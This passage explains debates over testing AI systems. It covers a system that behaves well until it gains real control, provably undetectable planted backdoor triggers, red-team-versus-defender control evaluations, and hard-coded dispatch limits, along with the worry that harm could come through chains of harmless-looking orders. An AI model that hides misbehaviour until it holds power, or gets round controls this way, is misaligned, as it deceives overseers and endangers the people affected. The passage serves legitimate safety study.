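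Some researchers conclude that no behavioural test could be enough to justify trusting a sufficiently capable system, because it could behave well until it saw something that testers cannot fake, such as a year of real control over a city's hospitals. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find. Their theorem concerns deliberate sabotage and does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers.

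Others think people can make tests good enough by changing what they test. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed that developers assume the system is trying to cause harm and test whether their safeguards would stop it. A team of attackers makes the system misbehave as cleverly as they can, while a team of defenders tries to catch it. Because the system's good behaviour is no longer the main evidence, it matters less whether the system recognises the test. But the attackers have to be at least as inventive as the system, which becomes harder to establish as systems improve.

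Akkil and colleagues favour limits that software enforces regardless of what an agent decides. A dispatch program could block any order that leaves the southern district without an ambulance, and engineers could test that it does so without knowing the AI system's aims. The sceptics can accept this for ambulances, where the council knows which orders to forbid. They doubt that anyone could list the orders to forbid for a system with wide powers, because it might cause harm through a series of orders that each look harmless.
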